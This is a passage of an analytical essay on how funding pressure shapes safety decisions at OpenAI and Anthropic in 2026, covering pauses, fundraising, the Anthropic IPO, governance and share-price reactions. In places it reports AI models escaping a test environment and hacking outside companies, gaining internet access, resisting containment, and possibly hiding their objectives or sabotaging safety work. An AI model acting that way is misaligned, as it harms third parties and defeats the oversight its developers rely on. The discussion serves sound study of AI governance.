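The race models assume that a lab can always pay for its next month of research, but OpenAI can't count on that. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), citing the Financial Times, puts the company's operating loss at $13.5 billion in one quarter of 2026, so its valuation doesn't rest on current profits. Its shares don't trade on an exchange, so it must persuade private investors each time it needs money. Yet OpenAI stopped part of its research twice in 2026, the second time while it was seeking $30 billion. This is not what we would expect if fear of running out of money makes a lab hurry.

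### Who can refuse

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 added a company that could take investors' money. The company capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and had a duty to the mission of benefiting humanity.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Employees had been about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, so they had financial reasons, as well as loyalty, for wanting him back. The board had the legal power to refuse to reinstate him, but he returned within five days.

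Investors later put conditions on their money. SoftBank led a $40 billion round in March 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion, and said the total could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company. It completed the rest of the restructuring on October 28, two months before SoftBank's deadline, becoming a public benefit corporation and removing its cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft has 27%, and OpenAI has agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to The Information.

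SoftBank's condition changed who receives the profits more than who can block the company's decisions. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. Delaware's attorney general also secured a term requiring directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety. Directors of a public benefit corporation usually have to weigh both. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time, and in 2023 a more independent board had failed to enforce its decision to remove Sam Altman.

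Altman says the structure lets OpenAI be careful. He told Fortune that the company must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

### The promise of a fifth of the compute

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new "superalignment" team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It broke up in May 2024, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

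A lack of willing investors can't explain why OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of chips, because OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion five months after the team broke up. Chips were scarce, and any that the team used could not train or run a product. When a company's valuation depends on growth, chips look more valuable when they are used to produce it, so investors may have influenced how OpenAI allocated its chips without ever mentioning safety.

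OpenAI also spent less time on testing. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who had once had months now had days. One tester said testers had found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient, which is plausible for abilities testers already know to look for.

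The second report came out less than two weeks after the SoftBank round, but the newspaper's sources blamed competition. Neither report mentions a demand from investors.

### Money and safety in 2026

The Information was first to report the talks that led to OpenAI's next big funding round, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Mulls Funding at $750 Billion Value, Information Says* (2025). In January, IFR's *OpenAI faces financial crunch point* (2026) put the company's shortfall for the year at $20 billion, as bills from suppliers came due. The estimate came from investment banks that wanted OpenAI's business and would earn fees if it raised more.

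On March 31 OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion of committed capital at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. Excluding it, the valuation was $730 billion, the same figure that Bloomberg's *OpenAI Funding on Track to Top $100 Billion in Latest Round* (2026) had given in February. The investors included Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft, which all sell OpenAI chips or cloud services. OpenAI's spending commitments to Microsoft and Amazon alone, $250 billion and $38 billion, equal nearly six years of revenue at the rate it reported in September.

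| 2026 | Money | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| June | OpenAI files confidentially for an IPO, and newspapers report that it may wait until 2027 | |
| July | | OpenAI's models break out of a test environment and hack other companies |
| August | The finance chief tells staff to expect a listing in 2027 | First pause, with the largest training run still on hold afterwards |
| September | Investors offer $1.2 trillion, and OpenAI seeks $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more | OpenAI releases Astra, then begins a second pause on September 20 |
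| October | OpenAI lowers its target to $1.25 trillion, then to $20 billion of new money | The pause ends on October 1, and OpenAI fires three safety researchers on October 9 |
| November | OpenAI has raised $11 billion to $15 billion | Axios reports that staff think the strongest models are unsafe to release |
| December | The round is still open | |

### Two pauses

The July hack reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four services that OpenAI did not name. On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. In its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had committed to pausing development at that level (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

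OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the largest planned run was still on hold afterward, and that new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

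OpenAI's pause therefore resulted partly from a rule it had written years earlier, when less money was at stake. The company can change that rule, and was already rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made one unnecessary. OpenAI slowed down anyway, whereas the strictest race models predict that a competitor will not.

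The pause barely delayed OpenAI's products, and the company kept expanding into new domains while its largest research run was on hold. It released Astra in early September, less than four weeks after finding that the model might be Critical. On September 10 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for banks that ran on Astra, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had just described a push into chip design, life sciences and financial services (Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

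In the second, broader pause, from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that frontier training now runs without a live connection and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That figure excludes the time needed to detect a problem and decide whether to pause. Under the August rules, the monitoring system aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the work.

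Revenue of $50 billion a year and a quarterly loss of $13.5 billion imply that OpenAI spent about $26 billion a quarter, or $4 billion in two weeks, which is a rough upper limit on the cash cost of the second pause. That is 0.3% of a $1.25 trillion valuation. Under the waiting rule from the real options section, the pause paid off for shareholders if it cut the chance of a company-ending accident by 0.3 percentage points, plus enough to cover whatever the company lost to rivals and in funding.

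The true cash cost was probably much lower, because chips that a pause frees from research can at least partly be used to serve paying customers. In early September OpenAI had stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month plan because Astra's users were taking up its capacity (Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The loss to rivals is harder to estimate. OpenAI says it suffered competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but it was also arguing for common rules at the time, so it had a reason to stress this.

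### What safety now costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute (the computing used to run models rather than train them) being monitored. The 2023 promise was also for 20%, but it was for one team's research and was measured against the chips OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's compute has grown tenfold since then, keeping the promise in full would have taken 2% of today's total, spread over four years. The compute used for monitoring grows with the amount of inference monitored. If a quarter of OpenAI's compute is monitored inference, monitoring takes 5% of the total.

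Monitoring is also harder to cut quietly than safety research, because OpenAI has said publicly that certain training cannot run without it. A research team can gradually lose access to chips as its requests are refused, which reportedly happened to the superalignment team.

During the second pause OpenAI called for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable and are already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says labs should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star." Altman had gone further in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), saying that OpenAI should neither train nor release a model without a credible case. By November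 the company had introduced safety cases, along with a review before each model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

OpenAI still decides for itself whether a safety case is good enough, while a drug company has to convince the FDA. The foundation's safety committee is the closest thing to an outside judge, but it can only halt activities it finds out about.

### Why the money fell short

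OpenAI announced its first pause on August 18. Four weeks later, the Financial Times reported that large investors had approached the company about a round at $1.2 trillion, 41% above its March valuation. OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, according to The New York Times (Dina (2026), *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). The pause evidently did not frighten these investors. Unlike most delays, which make a product look worse, it may even have impressed them, because stopping work when a model is too good at hacking also reveals how capable the model is.

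On October 25, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, reported that the round's valuation had been cut to $1.25 trillion, with investors from the United Arab Emirates and the fund Coatue leading. At the end of the month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion. Some investors had reduced their share by that Friday's deadline, and AI stocks fell sharply the same day (HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026)). A source told Reuters on November 7 that OpenAI had received $11 billion (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026)). Five days later, CNBC put the total at $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

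The second pause came between the high offer and the cuts, so it could in principle have caused the cuts. But Landymore recounts that the investors who spoke to the Financial Times gave other reasons. They complained that OpenAI's accounts were opaque and that it was spending too fast. In September it told them that its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had said a month earlier. They could also buy into Anthropic, which was about to list its shares and had lost far less money.

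The revenue correction alone could explain the lower price. It cut the revenue figure investors were using by more than a quarter, while OpenAI's target valuation fell by about a tenth. At $1.25 trillion, OpenAI was still valued at 25 times its annual revenue, compared with roughly 22 times for Anthropic on its first day of trading. The $1.25 trillion price was also slightly above what investors had offered in September, so it was lower mainly relative to OpenAI's target.

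Safety may have mattered indirectly. Landymore also mentions fear of a regulatory crackdown after the Democrats won the midterm elections, and the July hack of Hugging Face was one of the incidents that had made AI safety a political issue. If that fear influenced investors, they were reacting to the accident and its consequences, and a pause that prevented another accident would be in their interest.

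OpenAI could disappoint investors for a while without running out of money. The missing $10 billion would have covered a little over two months of operating losses, and March's $122 billion would cover about nine quarters if all of it arrived and OpenAI had no other bills. Friar told staff in August that the March round gave the company flexibility over when to list. So the model in which a company hurries because its cash may run out hardly applied in September. It would apply better in a year if losses continue and investors stay wary.

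### An ill-advised moment to list

On September 11 Altman ruled out an IPO in 2026. He told Fortune that concerns about AI safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public" and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. He wanted time to work out what safety would require and how companies and governments could cooperate. He was also thinking about how a listing would affect OpenAI's freedom to act, since he defended its odd structure in the same interview.

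OpenAI was considering a delay before the Hugging Face hack. The New York Times reported on June 25 that the company was leaning towards a 2027 listing, and that the poor trading of SpaceX's newly listed shares was a main consideration. A day later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was weighing a listing as late as 2027. According to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026), Altman had reportedly rejected an earlier listing at a lower price and was holding out for $1 trillion. In August, CNBC quoted Friar telling staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

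Safety can therefore at most have confirmed a decision that OpenAI was already close to making. Valuation had become a weaker reason to wait by September, though, because investors were offering more than the $1 trillion Altman had reportedly wanted. OpenAI's finances seem a better explanation. The company was losing billions and about to correct its revenue figure, and a listing would have made both public. Private funding made waiting possible. A person familiar with the September talks told Bloomberg that the new round could let OpenAI delay the listing by one or two quarters.

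Some investors were less patient than Altman. SoftBank expected to own about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, and its shares fell by as much as 13% after the June reports. OpenAI is unlisted, so SoftBank's share price is the nearest substitute for an event study. The fall suggests that some investors react badly to a delayed listing, but it can't show whether they would react the same way to a delayed model. OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

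### The people who do the safety work

Safety investment also includes staff, and OpenAI has lost many of its senior safety staff. By August, its head of safety systems, head of ethics and two other safety leaders had left in quick succession. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without the August pause. If he is right, employees' pressure for caution outweighed investors' pressure for speed. Investors had reason to side with the employees, since CNBC reported that a run of executive departures had made some investors nervous.

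On October 9 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. It said the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests labs' models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement.

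Neither side mentioned investors. A company that is raising money and preparing a listing has reasons to guard its information closely, but competition alone would give it the same reasons. The firings may still hurt the company, because outside evaluators such as METR can vouch for a cautious delay only if staff feel free to talk to them.

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 24, 2026) reports that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the companies' public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, others want training to stop, and staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

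A lab that withholds a model from the public can still release it later. In the meantime, the lab can use the model to speed up its own research, so the danger inside the company and much of the race between labs remain. But an unreleased model earns nothing from customers, and OpenAI's investors have paid for a share of future customer spending. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. If they do, the company may have to hold its initial public offering while its strongest model is unreleased.

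## Anthropic: a safety-focused developer on the stock market

Sam Altman thought worries about AI safety made 2026 a bad year for OpenAI to go public. Anthropic, which promotes itself on safety more than any other frontier lab, listed its shares that November. Former OpenAI researchers founded the company in 2021, hoping that a careful company among the leaders would make the others more careful. Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic announced that its next model would be late, so investors soon had to judge how caution affected the company's value.

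### Safety as a selling point and a danger

Anthropic's chief executive calls its strategy a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how it works in recruiting. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that leading speeds up the whole field. Founders who believe this want Anthropic to lead for the sake of safety, while shareholders want it to lead for profit, so it is hard to tell from the company's speed which group is setting it.

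Anthropic has also lost business over its principles. In February 2026 it refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Courts have since ruled both ways, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could make other customers delay purchases or stay away. Yet its valuation, including newly raised money, rose from $380 billion that February to $965 billion in May. Fast revenue growth probably explains most of the rise, but the dispute evidently did not deter many investors.

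Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26. Some 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks, and in them Anthropic states that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to look like a normal business. The warning is plain enough, but Mowshowitz is right that it is brief and that most of the alignment problems appear as ordinary business risks. A prospectus is also a poor guide to a company's real intentions. Lawyers list every danger they can think of, since shareholders may sue over one that the company left out, and a company gains little by promising to spend money on caution.

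One of the risks concerns the pace of development. Anthropic's models write "a large and growing share" of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in the next model. Anthropic adds that it may become less able to measure alignment because its models have become better at concealing their objectives.

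Mowshowitz sees "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the core of the business plan, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. By early November the company had amended the prospectus to say that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*). So the growth investors paid for depends on the same activity that Anthropic describes as one of its gravest dangers.

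### Plenty of cash, with some strings

Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, which produced the widely reported $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The banks then used their option to buy another 147 million, bringing the sale to $93.5 billion when it closed on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold about $2 billion of that, so the company received roughly $91.6 billion before fees. Together with the $132 billion it held at the end of September, that comes to about $220 billion.

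Anthropic had spent little of its investors' money before then. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still had $131 billion. In Boyle and Guthrie's model, the fear of running out of cash makes a company launch too early, but that fear barely applies to Anthropic.

Sharma (2026) suggests in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that an AI company's board should calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving any launch. Anthropic could afford such a delay. Its commitments for the coming year were $69.8 billion, so meeting 90 days of them with no revenue would take about $17 billion, or 8% of its cash.

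Some of Anthropic's funding does reward speed. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of that funding to revenue targets. That resembles the payment SoftBank withheld from Cruise until its cars were ready, though $30 billion is only about a seventh of Anthropic's cash. The notes in Rijo's title cover rent on chips and carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. If all $42 billion were outstanding, the interest would be $3.8 billion in the first year and the debt would double in about eight years. A company with that much debt needs to keep growing, but the interest from a few weeks' delay would not make it rush.

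Quarterly results may matter more. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable because of its $3.9 billion of cash flow in the first half of 2026. For the third quarter, he cites revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies an adjusted profit of about $1.8 billion. Under ordinary accounting, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. Most of the difference is probably stock-based pay, which adjusted figures usually exclude.

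Investors watched the growth rate anyway. When they learned in October that quarterly growth had slowed to about 45%, Anthropic's value on prediction markets fell by around 4%. Mowshowitz thinks the fall was small because customers already knew that the company's recent models had compared poorly with OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, investors penalise a lab for falling behind, and do so before it publishes its accounts.

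### Who can stop a release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the company's own rules for developing more dangerous models. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A 2026 revision withdrew the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. The policy now relies more on published risk reports, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a report is good enough for the company to proceed.

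The one important exception is when the case for proceeding rests mainly on the argument that other companies' AI already creates the danger, so Anthropic's adds little. Sharma reports that both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then explicitly approve. Competitors in Tan's race model reason in the same way, each launching because it expects the other to launch something equally dangerous. Anthropic has therefore put its strictest check on the argument most likely to produce a race, though the people who must approve may well believe that argument too.

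Before each release, a team at Anthropic also tests how much the model could help a hacker. The company says it may delay a model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use based on its assessments. It decides each case separately, so outsiders cannot identify a test result that would oblige it to stop. OpenAI's August pause, by contrast, was based on a level of hacking ability that it had specified in advance.

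If Amodei proceeded against good advice, the board could replace him. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document that contains the prospectus, sets out who chooses the directors:

| Holder | What it controls | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| Founders' company | 50.1% of the general vote, including on the other directors | None from this share |
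| Employees other than founders | A vote on a few limited matters | None from these shares |
| Public shareholders | One vote per share | Yes |
| Mainly strategic business partners | No vote, except where the law requires one | Yes |

Anthropic sold only one of these five classes, the one for the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A shareholder who wants faster releases can sell or complain, but has no realistic chance of outvoting the founders.

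The balance between the founders and the trust is less clear. Mowshowitz claims that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely. His claim seems to conflict with the cover page, because the founders' 50.1% does not count in elections for the trust's directors, who hold four of the seven seats according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). But he also found that the founders and employees can overrule the trust by acting together. OpenAI's board lost in roughly this way in 2023, when nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive it had dismissed. Anthropic's employees could also use their vote to support caution, and many of them joined for that reason.

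The trust's majority was also incomplete shortly before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October its directors were Chris Liddell, Reed Hastings of Netflix and Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis, and that its fourth seat was vacant. If the vacancy caused a tie, the chief executive could break it. Mowshowitz sees the trust as a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and these choices support his view. Directors with that background would probably notice reckless management, but they might not recognise when a training run is reckless.

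Outside investors can do little if the trust neglects its purpose. Sharma explains that to enforce the trust agreement, a shareholder or group must own at least 10% of the relevant voting shares, have held them for a year and keep them until the lawsuit ends. Nobody who bought on the first day can therefore sue before November 2027, and a 10% holding would cost on the order of $100 billion. Shareholders who want more caution have hardly more power over the company than those who want it to move faster.

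### What the delay amounts to

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January because it had decided to require better security and alignment first. It may wait longer if progress disappoints. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, Nolan reports. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

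In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators but would not slow down on its own. Five weeks later, Anthropic slowed down a little without waiting for its rivals.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, drew comments from some readers who doubted that the delay was real. One asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining a batch of models and would have spent these weeks refining them anyway. Another answered that an employee would probably expose the company if it were using the announcement as cover for racing. Outsiders can't check the training schedule. The transfers are better evidence, because moving more than 100 people off the teams that build models takes labor away from development whatever the schedule was. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic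 could also confirm what the company does with the time.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is the delay to the start of the next pretraining run, whereas the AI Futures Project estimates the delay to dangerous capabilities, given that Anthropic keeps looking for better methods in the meantime. Its median estimate is two to three days, which it thinks is slightly too low (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

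In the same modelling, the 14-day wait matters more than delaying a single run, because it applies to every new model. If Anthropic kept to the wait while AI gradually took over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. However, Anthropic has promised only a trial of the wait. The forecasts are very uncertain, but the ranking is plausible because a lab that delays one run can make up much of the lost time elsewhere.

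The delay cost shareholders little. Six weeks of Anthropic's commitments come to about $8 billion, or 0.5% of its valuation at the time, and most of the chips had other uses. Under the waiting rule from the real options section, the delay paid off if it cut the chance of a company-ending accident by half a percentage point, plus enough to offset whatever Anthropic lost to rivals. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, so he would consider that a low threshold. But a two- or three-day postponement does very little by itself to reduce the danger, so the benefit has to come from what the security and alignment teams get done by January.

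Sharma asked whether anyone at Anthropic can insist on caution when it means missing a revenue target. The delay did not settle this, because customers could still buy all the existing models. Holding back a finished model in a quarter when sales were slowing would be much harder.

### The share price on November 30

An event study of the delay is difficult because November 30 was only Anthropic's seventh day of trading, so there is little record of how its shares normally move.

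| Trading day | Closing price | Change | Nasdaq index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (November 19) | $97.17 | +17% from the offer price | −2.3% |
| 5 (November 25) | about $82.80 | −15% over four days | not included |
| 6 (November 27) | about $91.90 | +11.0% | +2.3% |
| 7 (November 30) | about $106.30 | +15.9% | +1.5% |

The first row comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), and the sixth day's rise comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). For November 30, 24/7 Wall St. reports a price of $106.28 and a rise of 15.7%, while Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) reports a rise of 15.86%. The two prices in between are calculated from the percentages.

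The rise was therefore more than twice the 7% jump at the opening. Subtracting the Nasdaq's movement leaves about 14%, but that assumes Anthropic's stock moves in step with the index. On November 27 it rose almost five times as much as the Nasdaq. If it usually responds that strongly to the market, the market would account for 7 points of the rise on November 30, leaving about 9%. Two or three days of data aren't enough to tell which figure is more accurate.

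The unexplained part of the rise, 9% to 14%, was large even for this share, but at most about two and a half times its typical daily movement. Spreading the 15% fall evenly over the second to fifth trading days gives 4% a day, and including the 11% rise on the sixth brings the typical daily movement to about 6%. The true figure must be higher, because the fall was uneven. AI shares surged on November 23 and dropped again the next day, Anthropic among them (Choe (2026), in *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market*).

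The timing also counts against the delay as the main cause. At 6:13 that morning in New York, the German site finanzen.net was already reporting a rising share price and speculation about a code-breaking result (*Anthropic-Aktie im Aufwind*, 2026). Axios reported the delay at about 9:07 (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). When trading opened at 9:30 with the 7% jump, investors had already had a weekend of rumours and more than 20 minutes to react to the delay. The shares then gained about another 8% during the day, and were up 17% a few minutes before the close (东方财富网, *Anthropic股价尾盘涨幅扩大至17%*, 2026).

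Other companies' shares moved as if investors were thinking about encryption, and a late training run at Anthropic would not explain those moves. Among security companies, Palo Alto Networks rose by about 10%, CrowdStrike by 8% and Cloudflare by 11%. Companies tied to cryptocurrencies, which depend on encryption, fell. Strategy lost 2.5% and Coinbase 2.9%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

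The rumour turned out to be mostly wrong. Anthropic's models had found a theoretical shortcut for attacking encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers, which threatens nothing in use today (Betz (2026), in *Anthropic AI tests future encryption limits*). If the rumour alone had lifted the shares, they should have dropped once the papers appeared on Monday evening. But they held up on Tuesday morning (Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*) and reached a record of $123.18 on Thursday (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026)). Investors may have admired the research even though it was harmless. AI shares were also recovering from a terrible month, and Anthropic had fallen further than most.

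### Three ways to read the reaction

Amodei would presumably like to think that investors value caution. They had a reason to, because the Democrats' midterm victories had raised the prospect of tougher AI rules, according to the Associated Press' *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). A lab that slows itself down might face milder rules, or at least be ready for tougher ones. But the price movements don't show whether investors acted on this motive or on the others.

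Investors may instead have taken the delay as a sign of strength. A lab in a weak position can't easily give up six weeks or move its best engineers, so one that does both may be confident of its lead. Amodei also said that no accident had prompted the decision, which removed the most worrying explanation. But a lab with a disappointing model could also announce a safety delay.

The delay was most likely too small to matter to the price. If all of Anthropic's future profits arrived six weeks late, its valuation should fall by about 1.2%, or $19 billion, at a 10% required return. If profits slipped by only two or three days, in line with the AI Futures estimate, the loss would be about $1 billion. The share price typically moves by 6% or more a day, which would hide either effect. To stand out, the delay would have had to change the valuation by around 12%, or $200 billion.

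The rise on November 30 is therefore weak evidence that investors reward caution, and only slightly better evidence that they tolerate it. They probably did not consider the delay a disaster, unless the rumours offset what would have been a very large fall. They might react differently to a six-month delay, since a lab that far behind could permanently lose customers and staff.

The reaction probably could not have changed the decision either, because Anthropic had collected its IPO money ten days earlier and the founders controlled the vote. A private lab in the middle of a funding round would have had to consult its investors first.

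### Critics who want more than a delay

Many people who worry about AI risk no longer trust Anthropic. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers have also broken with the company, and some argue that it has pushed the industry towards self-improving AI.

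METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even if the company had stopped all work for six weeks out of 26, it would have produced as much in the remaining 20 weeks as in 40 weeks at the old pace. It stopped only one part of the work, so its caution in November was real but small compared with its acceleration over the year.

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a LessWrong post published the day before the announcement, predicted something close to it. The post argues that Anthropic means to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then finish the race. Its main objection is that the lead will probably be less than a month by then. If so, the plan depends on a pause that competition won't allow, and investors who paid for the lead will object most when Anthropic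 wants to give it up. The post also acknowledges that commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy and that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

Amodei replies that the Race to the Top never meant rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits to many mistakes but says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Until then, he considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. Commenters who defend him on LessWrong make an argument similar to Tan's account of distrust. They argue that if things have an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in the lead and only 60% with another developer in the lead, Anthropic would make everyone less safe by stopping alone.

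That defence depends on the 80%, which nobody outside the company can check. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that careful work will make AI turn out well. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he allows that Anthropic is an excellent company if the problems are of a kind its methods can solve. The prospectus gives some reason to doubt that they are, since Anthropic expects that it may become worse at telling whether its models are aligned.

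## Google, SpaceX and Safe Superintelligence: other ways to fund a frontier lab

Investors in Anthropic or OpenAI are buying an AI lab and little else. Google funds its lab largely from search and advertising. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, has owned the lab xAI since February 2026 and listed its shares in June. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a start-up, has raised about $8 billion from private investors and released nothing. Google releases models every few weeks, but if needing investors' money makes a lab hurry, Google should be the slowest of the three to release models and SSI the fastest.

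### Google: a lab inside a profitable company

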